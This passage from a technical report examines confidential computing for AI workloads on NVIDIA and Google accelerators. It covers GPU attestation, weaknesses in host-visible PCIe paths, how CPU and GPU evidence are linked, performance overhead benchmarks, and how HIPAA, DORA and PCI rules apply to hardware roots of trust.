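In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks the host from most control registers and from a protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory. Once a compute engine has accessed this region, it cannot access any other memory, and copy engines encrypt any data they move out. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU also disables its debugging port and performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. The server's management controller can still monitor the card's health but cannot access the customer's data.

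Gu and colleagues tested the register part of the firewall on an H100. They simulated an attacker with a program on the host that read the whole 16-megabyte register range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in each mode.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

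In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues say that the firewall hides 99.78% of the control registers. That probably overstates the effect, because four-fifths of the addresses returned only an error even with the protection off, so there may have been nothing at those addresses to hide. The drop in readable values, from about 333,000 to 1,042, is more informative and still very large.

NVIDIA says some registers must stay accessible so that the host can manage the GPU, but it has not published what the 1,042 exposed fields do or why the host needs them. Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain. Their scan only read the registers, so it does not show which ones an attacker could change.

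### What the GPU reports about itself

The GPU derives its attestation key by mixing a fused secret with measurements of its firmware, much as a DICE device derives its keys. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. A verifier then follows a chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | Supplied by | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | This key signs the GPU's reports |
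| Device identity | GPU | This is one particular NVIDIA GPU |
| Provisioner | Driver | Signs the device identity certificate |
| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
| Root | Driver, but the verifier uses its own copy | Where the verifier's trust begins |

The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false root and undermine the whole chain. It also queries an online NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

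The verifier next requests a report and sends the GPU a nonce, which the GPU includes in the signed report (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some firmware or configuration, and a block that identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these versions to download NVIDIA's signed reference files, then compares each record with the values they allow. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

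The records do not identify the AI model. The reference files cover NVIDIA's own driver and firmware, and NVIDIA could not know the right hash for a hospital's diagnostic model. The hospital still has to rely on the measured program from the previous section to check the weights inside the virtual machine. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (Rajwade, 2026) states that an accelerator's attestation report includes a hash of the model weights, but that does not fit NVIDIA's design.

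A failed attestation check does not stop anyone from using the GPU. Release notes by NVIDIA (2025) explain that the driver blocks work until somebody sets a "ready" flag. NVIDIA's attestation software can set the flag after a successful check, but a user can also set it by hand. In a developer mode that turns the performance counters back on, the flag is already set when the GPU starts. Attestation fails in that mode, but a tenant who skips the check could send patient data to a GPU with the counters exposed.

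### What the host could still see or change

Gu and colleagues also examined the traffic between a confidential virtual machine and its GPU. They used a server with AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs, assigned one GPU to the virtual machine, and identified six paths by which data cross the PCIe link.

| Path | What it carries | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the GPU System Processor | Management commands and replies | The host can see the queue's addresses, sizes and positions, and can change the positions |
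| Transfers through the GPU System Processor | Blocks of 8 to 4,096 bytes | The host cannot read the contents, but timing gives away large transfers |
| Memory faults | Reports of programs' memory errors | The host can see a pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Unified virtual memory | Commands that manage memory shared by the CPU and the GPU | The host can see and change the queue of the channel that sets up the others |
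| Memory wiping | Commands to erase freed memory | The host can read the commands and change the signals that report completion |
| CUDA | Model weights, user data and the programs that process them | Not established |

The calls to the GPU System Processor had the most serious weakness. The driver encrypts each command but leaves the command queue's headers and a table of memory addresses in plaintext. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can find it by looking for a memory page that starts with that page's address, then follow the other entries to the queue. The headers show when the driver is making calls and sometimes which kind. The attacker may also be able to make calls run out of order, twice or not at all by changing the pointers that mark the next item to read or write.

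On the second path, the researchers timed 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of up to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. An observer could therefore tell large transfers from small ones without decrypting anything. The fault pointer reveals less, since memory faults are rare.

On the virtual memory path, an attacker could point the exposed queue at a list of false commands, but SEC2 checks each command's signature and should reject them. The completion signals for memory wiping have no such protection, because SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it. An attacker who forges a signal could presumably make the driver treat memory as clean before it has been wiped. NVIDIA has reserved two keys for wiping in newer drivers, but one was still unused when Gu and colleagues examined them.

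These tests revealed information about the activity, such as its timing and the size of transfers, but none exposed model weights or user data, or altered a model's answer. For a hospital, the possible interference with commands is probably the greater concern, because confidential mode is supposed to guarantee that the computation runs as intended, as well as keep it secret. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information and disguising the differences in timing.

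The path that carries model weights and user data matters most to the hospital, but Gu and colleagues could examine it least because it runs through closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs. They could see these parts obtain session keys and call an encryption library, but could not confirm that they protect everything they should. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, provide some indirect evidence from a newer GPU, the B200. While 8.25 gibibytes travelled from the GPU to the virtual machine, they counted 17,505 calls to the decryption function, which processed 8.44 gibibytes in total. This suggests that the GPU encrypts bulk data as NVIDIA says. However, Asad and Grunseid were studying performance and say they did not audit security.

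Because the firmware is closed, Gu and colleagues also could not settle which processor handles attestation and sets up confidential mode. An NVIDIA talk attributed both tasks to the Foundation Security Processor, but the company's patents attribute them to SEC2, and the evidence Gu and colleagues found favours SEC2. Nor could they observe how the GPU System Processor hands over to SEC2 during start-up. They argue that the division of labour does not affect security, since a customer has to trust both processors anyway.

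### Why the CPU's and the GPU's evidence must be linked

Suppose the hospital's key broker accepts a valid CPU report and a valid GPU report without checking that they come from the same server. A dishonest provider could start the confidential virtual machine on a server whose GPU has confidential mode switched off, and get the GPU report from a second, correctly configured server. Both signatures would be valid. A nonce would not help, because the provider could pass it on to the second server.

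A GPU report on its own also does not prove that the data is protected from the host. The GPU encrypts its traffic for whichever driver opened the session. If that driver runs in an ordinary virtual machine, the host can read the session keys and the patient data from the virtual machine's memory.

One solution is to include the GPU check in the software that the CPU measures. The approved image then contains the driver, the verifier and a rule that no data go to the GPU until the check succeeds. The CPU's report proves that this software started, and the software examines the GPU attached to its virtual machine. In the sequence that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, the driver opens the encrypted session before attestation. If the verifier then fetches the GPU's report over that session, the report comes from the same GPU that will receive the data.

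An outside service can also check both reports. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the company's attestation service, which evaluates the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements before the virtual machine receives any secrets. In the system by Schambach and colleagues, a component in the measured kernel requests the GPU's report, and the virtual machine sends both reports to a service that runs in its own trusted execution environment. Once the service accepts them, the component also measures the AI application. The service releases the decryption keys to the application only after this measurement. Without this extra step, an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and look for secrets.

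Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, put the GPU's report inside the CPU's. Their company, Manifold Labs, rents out servers that belong to anonymous owners, so it cannot assume that a machine's operator is honest. Software in the virtual machine obtains the GPU report and places it in a field of the CPU report reserved for user data. The CPU then signs the whole report, so nobody can later swap in a different GPU report without invalidating the signature. Manifold's key broker checks both the CPU's measurements and the GPU report inside. Each server must repeat the procedure with a new nonce about every 72 minutes and gets no more work if it fails. NVIDIA, by contrast, describes attestation as typically happening once, at start-up.

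The shared signature is reliable only if the software that filled in the field is trustworthy. A CPU signs whatever data the virtual machine supplies, including a GPU report copied from elsewhere, so the verifier must also check that the measurement matches software known to request the report from the attached GPU. The link also depends on the CPU's attestation key staying secret.

If the hospital in the previous section moves its model to a GPU, the image also includes NVIDIA's driver and a GPU verifier, and the auditor has to examine both. The hospital's policy should also require that confidential mode is on, developer mode is off, and the GPU's firmware is recent enough. If the model needs several GPUs, every one has to pass.

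### Several GPUs and whole racks

The largest models do not fit in the memory of one GPU, so operators spread them over several. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between its chips, usually through switches. An attacker who can intercept this traffic could read or change the model's intermediate results.

On Hopper, the first software releases avoided the problem by allowing only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode in which one virtual machine receives all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server. NVIDIA says attestation in this mode covers both the GPUs and the switches. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs is encrypted, but traffic over NVLink is not.

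In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink. The reply confirmed that it could, and described the mode as an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security". According to the reply, an attacker would need an analyser for a proprietary protocol and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These obstacles make an attack harder but don't rule it out, so a hospital worried about technicians with physical access should probably not rely on them.

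Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic, but customers had to wait for the software. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper described a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted links, but according to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, each virtual machine was still limited to one GPU. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that their eight-GPU B200 systems were working with version 590 of the driver. NVIDIA now lists the feature for the B200 and the newer B300, and Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight B200s with encrypted links in 2026, with a modest loss of speed. They found that confidential mode blocks one function, the switches' ability to send the same data to several GPUs at once.

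The products also protect memory differently. The H100 keeps data unencrypted in memory inside the chip's package, where probing is difficult. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition uses separate memory chips and, according to NVIDIA's release notes, encrypts traffic between the GPU and those chips.

The bounce buffer should eventually disappear as well. Under a standard called TDISP, the virtual machine checks a device's identity and firmware and then lets it access private memory directly. A companion standard, IDE, encrypts the traffic on the PCIe link. Drivers would no longer have to choose which data to encrypt, a choice that Gu and colleagues regard as a source of mistakes. But direct access requires more trust in the GPU, since it can then read and write the virtual machine's private memory.

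Buyers may find that a Blackwell GPU does not yet work this way. The white paper lists direct access as an option for compatible CPUs, GPUs and drivers, but elsewhere calls it a future alternative. Gu and colleagues report that driver 590 still supported only bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, according to its release notes, and that Linux gained initial support for encrypted PCIe links in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid's B200s were still using bounce buffers in June 2026.

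NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends the protection from one server to a rack. NVIDIA states that confidential computing covers the whole Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 NVIDIA CPUs. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every bus between them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported in June 2026 that production had begun, and named Microsoft Azure and IBM Cloud among the providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page lists Rubin as a supported platform, but refers readers to a separate page for the exact combinations of GPU, CPU and deployment. Blackwell's encrypted links took a long time to arrive, so that separate page is worth checking before signing a contract. Gu and colleagues tested only a single H100, so their results also don't show how well the rack's protection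 works.

### Google's TPUs and other designs

Google runs many of its models on TPUs (tensor processing units), accelerators it designs itself. Part of their root of trust is outside the accelerator. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes Titan as a low-power microcontroller on servers, network equipment and other devices. Google uses it to identify each machine and measure its firmware. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes a second root of trust inside each chip package, the Caliptra block described earlier. Titan also sits between a machine and the flash memory it starts from. According to InfoQ (2025), Google extended this architecture to TPUs from the sixth generation, called Trillium.

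Google uses TPUs in Private AI Compute, a service that runs its AI models on users' private data. InfoQ describes an AMD-based trusted execution environment for both CPU and TPU workloads, but the diagram in Google's technical brief shows AMD's technology protecting a secure enclave and the model running on a separate "hardened TPU platform" with Titan. A front-end server opens encrypted channels to the model servers, which Google brings into service only after they pass attestation. Under this arrangement, which the brief calls transitive trust, a user who trusts the front-end server relies on it and on Google to have checked the model servers.

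The TPU platform has a hardware root of trust, but Google's documents attribute the encrypted, isolated memory to the AMD processors. They do not describe a confidential mode in the TPU itself like NVIDIA's, which has a protected memory region and produces a signed report that a customer can check against published reference values. Rajwade, an architect at Google Cloud, writes that TPUs also encrypt data moving between chips. That would protect the connections, but each chip still has to hold data in plaintext while it calculates. The article's mistake about model weights is also a reason to confirm this claim in Google's own specifications.

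A root of trust without a confidential mode can still stop altered firmware from running and prove to the operator which firmware started, but it does not stop the operator from reading the processor's memory. For example, an H100 with confidential mode switched off has the same fused key and still runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, but the host's administrators can read its memory.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for the company's phones and computers, runs partly in Google's data centres. Google Cloud says that Titan secures the start-up of those machines, while Intel's TDX and the confidential mode of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs protect data during processing. A hospital that rents AI capacity from a large provider may therefore get different guarantees depending on which accelerator runs its model, so it should ask for evidence from the accelerator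 as well as the server.

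## How much speed and money does the protection cost?

A root of trust that a machine uses only at start-up usually adds a few seconds to each start and doesn't slow the machine afterwards. Confidential mode, which encrypts data while the machine works on them, slows it for as long as it runs. In published tests, this mode cut the output of AI servers by between about 1% and more than half, depending mostly on the software and the kind of request. Organisations also need staff time to keep their approved measurements up to date.

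### The cost of starting up

Recording a measurement takes very little time. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) timed one register update in a virtual TPM at about 6 milliseconds, or 10.5 milliseconds if the software encrypted its commands to the TPM. Recording a hundred measurements during start-up would therefore take about a second or less.

Secure boot also adds little delay on ordinary computers. *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO* (2024) found no significant delay from basic secure boot, and about five extra seconds with a unified kernel image, which packs the kernel and its start-up files into one signed file. The delay can matter more on small devices. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023) cites experiments in which secure boot lengthened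 start-up by 25% and 65%.

Remote attestation adds another second or so. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds for a confidential virtual machine with an H200, a Hopper GPU. Their verifier ran on the same server and skipped some checks, so a real one would take longer. NVIDIA points out that attestation does not delay individual requests. Even a server that repeated it every 72 minutes, as Manifold Labs requires, would spend less than 0.1% of its time attesting.

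### Where the continuing cost arises

The GPU itself calculates almost as fast in confidential mode as in normal mode, because a firewall protects its internal memory and it does not have to decrypt the data for each calculation. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a B300, a Blackwell GPU, multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing.

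The protection slows work when data or commands enter or leave the GPU. Normally the GPU reads the server's memory directly, at about 55 gigabytes a second in Yin and Wang's tests. In confidential mode the CPU must encrypt the data and pass them through the bounce buffer, and the rate fell to about 11 gigabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid attribute the limit to encryption software that uses only one processor core per GPU. Yin and Wang raised the rate to about 34 gigabytes a second by running several programs in parallel, each with its own encrypted channel.

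Commands slow down too. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds to send the GPU one piece of work, compared with 3.45 normally.

The CPU may also have to wait. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU sends each token back to the CPU. Normally the CPU prepares the next step during the copy. In confidential mode, the program that requested the copy has to wait for it to finish, and the GPU may be idle in the meantime.

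If a model runs on several GPUs, they exchange intermediate results for every token. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs had 10–18% less bandwidth and took 14.5 microseconds to deliver a small message, up from 3.7. The encryption is probably not the main reason for the delay. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports nearly the same delay on Hopper, which leaves these links unencrypted. Verma and Drean, who work for Tinfoil, another vendor, suspect that NVIDIA's closed firmware is the cause.

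Models too large for one server lose more speed, because confidential mode stops GPUs in different servers from exchanging data directly over the network. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without confidential mode.

Slow transfers also delay the start of an AI service, because the model weights have to cross the same encrypted path. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model with standard software. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel. For a hospital that starts a new virtual machine for each batch of scans, loading time could matter more than the delay from attestation.

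### The Blackwell benchmark

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, whose company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing and benefits from a low figure. They ran each test on a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs, first with confidential mode on in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, then with it off in an ordinary virtual machine. Both runs used the same GPUs and the same copy of the model.

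The table shows how much throughput (tokens produced per second) each language model lost. SGLang and vLLM are widely used programs for running such models. "Patched" means that SGLang included changes designed for confidential mode.

| Model and workload | GPUs | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang, 16–64 requests at once | 1 | 34–39% less throughput |
| Qwen3.5-9B, standard vLLM, 8 requests at once | 1 | 33% less |
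| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, standard SGLang, 16–64 requests at once | 1 | 1.7–2.8% less |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang, ten mixes of prompt and answer length | 1 | 1.2% less (median), 6.5% at worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | 8 | 2.8–3.6% less |
| The same | 4 | 1.5% less |
| The same, but with 256-token answers | 8 | 14.4% less |
| Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang, prompts of 4,000–32,000 tokens | 8 | 11.1% less for the shortest, 1.9% for the longest |
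| Training a model with 41 billion parameters | 8 | Each step takes 13% longer |
| Training a model with about 43 billion parameters, of a type that uses only part of itself for each token | 8 | Each step takes 11% longer |

Delays followed the same pattern. With 64 requests at once, users of Qwen3-8B would have waited 409 milliseconds for the first token, up from 259, and 8.28 milliseconds for each later token, up from 5.48. Users of Nemotron would have waited 1,454 milliseconds for the first token, up from 1,421, and 22.17 milliseconds for each later token, up from 21.81.

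Nemotron lost so little speed because its design already prevents SGLang from preparing the next step while the current one runs, so confidential mode had no overlap to remove. The patches help other models by moving the wait to a separate thread so the main program can continue.

Asad and Grunseid put the performance loss of a well-configured system at 1–3%. The patches were not yet standard when they ran their tests, so a buyer who installs ordinary software should expect losses closer to those in the first two rows of the table. Results also varied between runs. For MiniMax on eight GPUs, the same workload lost 4.8% in one run and 1.1% in another, so the table's range, which comes from two sets of repeated runs, is more reliable than a single result.

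### Why short requests lose more

The Qwen3.5-9B test shows how a fixed cost can become a large percentage. The GPU worked on eight requests at once and produced one token for each in every step. At the normal rate of 1,772 tokens a second, a step took 8 ÷ 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid put the number of commands per step at about 185, and confidential mode added 12.25 microseconds to each:

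185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The protection adds 2.27 milliseconds to each step, which should bring the step to 6.78 milliseconds and throughput to 1,180 tokens a second. Measured throughput was 1,179 tokens a second, 33% lower than without protection. If each step had contained 20 milliseconds of calculation, the same added time would have reduced throughput by only 10%.

Yin and Wang dispute the explanation but not the pattern. They examined a similar slowdown in vLLM on a B300, ruled out the overhead of sending commands, and traced nearly all of the slowdown to about six small copies per step. They used a different model and 128 simultaneous requests, so each explanation may be right for its own set-up. In both cases the added time per step was roughly fixed, so longer calculations would have meant a smaller proportional slowdown.

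Handling more requests at once also reduces the percentage slowdown, because the GPU does more work per step. Verma and Drean ran the large model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300 GPUs with standard vLLM. Confidential mode more than doubled the time between tokens for a single short request, but increased it by 49% with 32 long requests at once.

When a model runs on several GPUs, the protection slows short answers proportionally more than long ones. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they read the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. A hospital model that receives one scan and then calculates for several seconds should lose little speed. A chatbot that answers one short question at a time would probably lose much more.

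### How other tests compare

NVIDIA's headline figure for Blackwell is 98% of normal performance, but the table in the same article shows throughput losses of 1.0–7.5% for Qwen3.5-397B on B300s with patched SGLang. For its newer Rubin generation, NVIDIA promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" but gives no figures on its product page.

Other vendors report higher performance losses. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13–28% on B300s running standard vLLM when the GPU was busy, but only 1.1% when requests arrived slowly enough to leave it idle some of the time. For one model, changing a single setting recovered 57% of the loss. In training, Verma and Drean measured losses of 18–32%, more than Asad and Grunseid found. Verma and Drean's highest losses came from a method that updates only a small part of the model. This method requires less calculation, so the fixed overhead takes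 up a larger share of the training time.

The first benchmarks of the Hopper generation showed smaller losses. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Phala, reported that an H100 lost 6.9% of its speed with a model of 8 billion parameters and nothing measurable with one of 70 billion. But the larger model was producing only about 2.5 tokens a second, so almost any fixed overhead would have been too small to notice. Schambach and colleagues, a group of university researchers and staff from two companies, later measured overheads of 35–63% on an H200 with short prompts and answers.

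A faster GPU can lose a larger percentage of its speed to the protection. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10% of its speed on a slower Blackwell card and about 26% on a B300. The B300 finished its calculations sooner, but the encrypted transfers took about as long as on the slower card.

### What the lost speed costs in money

An operator can make up for lost throughput with more GPUs. A 3% loss requires about 3% more, but a 35% loss requires about 54% more. Wang, Waqas and Smith at Anonym, part of Mozilla, tested two models on one H100 in Google's cloud. Their paper, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), recommends starting with 15–25% spare capacity for similar machines, then testing with real requests.

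Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of throughput in confidential mode. As a share of normal throughput, the measure used in the rest of this section, the losses were 15.0% and 17.5%. The larger model also reached its maximum at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 40 normally, so a test under light load could lead an operator to buy too few machines.

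Confidential mode does not raise a GPU's power draw, but it can raise the energy used per token. Asad and Grunseid state that it does not raise energy use, because a waiting GPU draws less power. In their Qwen3-8B test with 64 requests, however, power fell from 687 to 543 watts while throughput fell by 39%, so each token took about 29% more energy. For Nemotron, the difference in energy per token was negligible.

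Small models may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 7B on Intel processors and found that TDX reduced throughput by less than 10% on a single processor. Using Google Cloud's spot prices, the discounted rates for spare capacity, they calculated that a confidential H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at about 128 simultaneous requests. Intel supported the research and supplied hardware.

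That comparison is between two kinds of protected machine, so it does not show what a provider charges for the protection. A buyer can work this out by comparing the hourly price of a confidential machine with that of the same machine without confidential mode, then allowing for the lost throughput. Chrapek and colleagues also note that NVIDIA does not offer confidential mode on older, cheaper GPUs such as the A100, so some buyers will have to pay for a newer chip.

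### The work of running it

Every update changes a measurement, so even routine firmware updates require approving new reference values. The C8s system from Asad and colleagues also requires a signed list of permitted containers, which the operator has to update whenever an application changes. The safest order is to approve the new value, update the machines and then withdraw the old value.

The operator does not control every update, because a cloud provider may change its servers' firmware and NVIDIA releases new GPU drivers. The verifier then has to support reference values that match the new versions. The open-source verifier that Schambach and colleagues used did not recognise some of the H200's measurements, so they skipped those. Skipping them is acceptable in a speed test, but in a hospital it would leave part of the GPU's firmware unchecked.

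Checks that continue after start-up can reject healthy machines. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment with Keylime, an open-source attestation system, in which unexpected operating system updates caused false rejections. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a test in which researchers simulated an attack by running a script that was missing from the approved list. Keylime cut the server off from the others within about three seconds. It would have done the same if the script had been harmless and somebody had forgotten to list it.

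Faults are also harder to investigate, partly because confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters. Asad and Grunseid found that on the B200, NVIDIA's profiling tool stopped tracing GPU activity and one standard timer could return negative durations. Software that uses this timer to choose the fastest method may then choose a slow one.

Asad and Grunseid had to switch the GPU to a debug mode to trace the slowdowns they found. A hospital should not use that mode with real patient data, so its engineers would need a separate test machine and artificial scans that reproduce the slowdown.

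## What do the rules in regulated sectors require?

Few rules require a hardware root of trust. Many of the computers the US military buys must have a TPM, payment companies must process PINs in certified hardware, and an industrial standard requires hardware protection for some keys at its higher security levels. Most other rules require a result, such as keeping patient data confidential or detecting altered software, and leave the method to the organisation. None of the rules covered here requires running an AI model in confidential mode or checking a GPU's attestation report.

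The table sorts the main duties into three groups. *Named* means the text mentions a root of trust, a TPM, an HSM or something similar, as a duty, an option or an example. *Result* means the rule requires an outcome that such hardware can help achieve. *Silent* means the hardware has no bearing on the duty.

| Rule | Duty | Group | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Protect electronic patient data | Result | In force |
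| Proposed HIPAA revision | Encrypt patient data at rest and in transit, among other duties | Result | Final action projected for July 2027 |
| FDA law and guidance on medical devices (US) | Give reasonable assurance that a connected device is secure | Result | Law in force since 2023; guidance not binding |
| DORA and its technical standard (EU) | Have an encryption policy that covers data in use "where necessary" | Result | In force since January 2025 |
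| PCI PIN Security | Process card PINs in secure devices such as HSMs | Named | In force by contract |
| PCI DSS | Protect the keys to stored card data; an HSM is one option | Named | In force by contract |
| DoD Instruction 8500.01 (US) | Buy computers with a TPM where configuration guides require one | Named | In force since 2014 |
| CMMC Level 3 (US) | Verify critical software with a root of trust or signatures | Named | Planned for November 2027; programme under review |
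| NIST SP 800-172 Revision 3 (US) | Detect unauthorised changes to software and firmware | Result | Final since May 2026; binding only by contract |
| FIPS 140-3 (US) | Use validated cryptographic modules, in hardware or software | Named | In force |
| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | Make high-risk AI accurate, robust and secure | Result | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 14 (EU) | Examine data for bias; allow human oversight | Silent | Same dates |
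| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Make digital products secure; stricter checks for security hardware | Named | Main duties from December 2027 |
| IEC 62443-4-2 | Check the start-up of industrial devices | Named | Published 2019; usually binding by contract |
| UN Regulation 155 | Manage cyber risks to vehicles; HSMs are an example | Named | All new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 |
| GDPR (EU) and HIPAA Privacy Rule (US) | Have a legal ground for using personal data | Silent | In force |

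### Health

The HIPAA Security Rule applies to US healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle electronic patient data for them. It requires them to control access, keep audit records and protect the data against improper alteration, but it does not name any security hardware. Even encryption is only "addressable", which means an organisation must assess whether encryption is reasonable in its circumstances and, if it is not, document why and adopt an equivalent measure where one is reasonable.

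HIPAA also exempts a hospital from notifying patients of a theft if the stolen data were properly encrypted and the thief did not obtain the key. Guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists acceptable encryption methods for data at rest and in transit, but none for data in a processor's memory. The hospital in the earlier example could probably rely on this exemption if somebody copied the encrypted scans from the cloud provider's disks, but probably not if somebody read the scans out of a running virtual machine.

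HIPAA still applies to a cloud provider that uses confidential computing. HHS treats a cloud provider as a *business associate*, the legal term for a contractor bound by the rules, even if it stores only encrypted patient data and has no key. The hospital therefore still needs a HIPAA contract with the provider.

HHS published a proposed revision of the HIPAA Security Rule on 6 January 2025. According to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, the revision would end the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures, expand the encryption requirements, and require multi-factor authentication and an inventory of technology assets. The encryption requirement would cover data at rest and in transit, so it would not require a hospital to encrypt scans while a model is processing them. Attestation could help keep the inventory accurate, but an ordinary inventory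 tool would also be enough.

The revision may never take effect in its proposed form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS moved the projected date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) says the proposal may still go ahead in some form, and Clark Hill thinks HHS may be considering a narrower version. Vendors who sell hardware as necessary for "the new HIPAA rule" are referring to a proposal that is not in force.

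For medical devices, the duties fall on the manufacturer. Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected devices to provide reasonable assurance that the devices are secure, to fix vulnerabilities and to list the software components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on premarket submissions, revised in June 2025, recommends hardware-based security where possible and cryptographic checks on firmware and software. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another method and justify it.

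A diagnostic AI model can be a medical device under US law, even if it consists only of software. Its maker must then supply security patches on a regular cycle, and faster for critical flaws. If customers use attestation, the maker should deliver new reference values with each patch. Otherwise, a hospital's key broker will not release keys to the patched version.

### Finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. A technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, sets out the encryption requirements, and Advisera's *Article 6* reproduces the relevant text. A financial firm must write an encryption policy based on its data classification and technology risk assessment. The policy must contain rules for encrypting data at rest and in transit, and for "the encryption of data in use, where necessary".

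This rule mentions encrypting data in use more directly than any other covered here, but the words "where necessary" refer back to the firm's own risk assessment. A bank may conclude that a model needs memory encryption on a rented server but not on the bank's own guarded servers. In either case, it should be able to show its supervisor how it reached that conclusion.

If a firm cannot encrypt data in use, the article requires it to process the data in a separated and protected environment, or take equivalent measures to keep the data confidential and intact. A trusted execution environment is one such environment, but a well-isolated ordinary server may be enough.

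In December 2025, a software maker asked the EU's supervisors whether DORA requires data in use to be encrypted, and whether its product for an IBM platform needed a particular mechanism. According to its published record, *3476*, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) rejected both questions because it considered the first clearly answered by the relevant article and the second a request for tailored advice. EIOPA is therefore unlikely to publish a list of approved technologies.

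The rules' wording is harder to apply to GPUs. An H100 in confidential mode still holds data in plaintext inside the chip's package, so a bank that writes "we encrypt data in use" overstates what the chip does. "We process data in a separated and protected environment" would probably be more accurate.

DORA also sets contractual requirements that a chip cannot meet, even with a valid attestation report for the server. A bank's contract with a cloud provider must cover terms such as where data are held and how the bank can leave. For critical functions, it must also give the bank audit rights.

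Payment-card rules are much more specific about hardware. They come from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the card networks founded, and companies accept them by contract. Under the PIN Security Requirements, a company may process cardholders' PINs only in secure cryptographic devices. Its HSMs need either the council's own approval or a certificate at Level 3 or higher under the US standard FIPS 140. A confidential virtual machine does not qualify, because it is not a separate device with an enclosure that responds to tampering.

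The broader Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) lets a company that stores card numbers protect the decryption keys by keeping them in an HSM or similar device, encrypting them under another key, or splitting them into parts. A model that scores transactions for fraud normally does not need PINs, so the PIN rules would not affect the server it runs on. If the model receives full card numbers, PCI DSS applies to that server whether or not it has a hardware root of trust.

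### Defence purchases and the TPM

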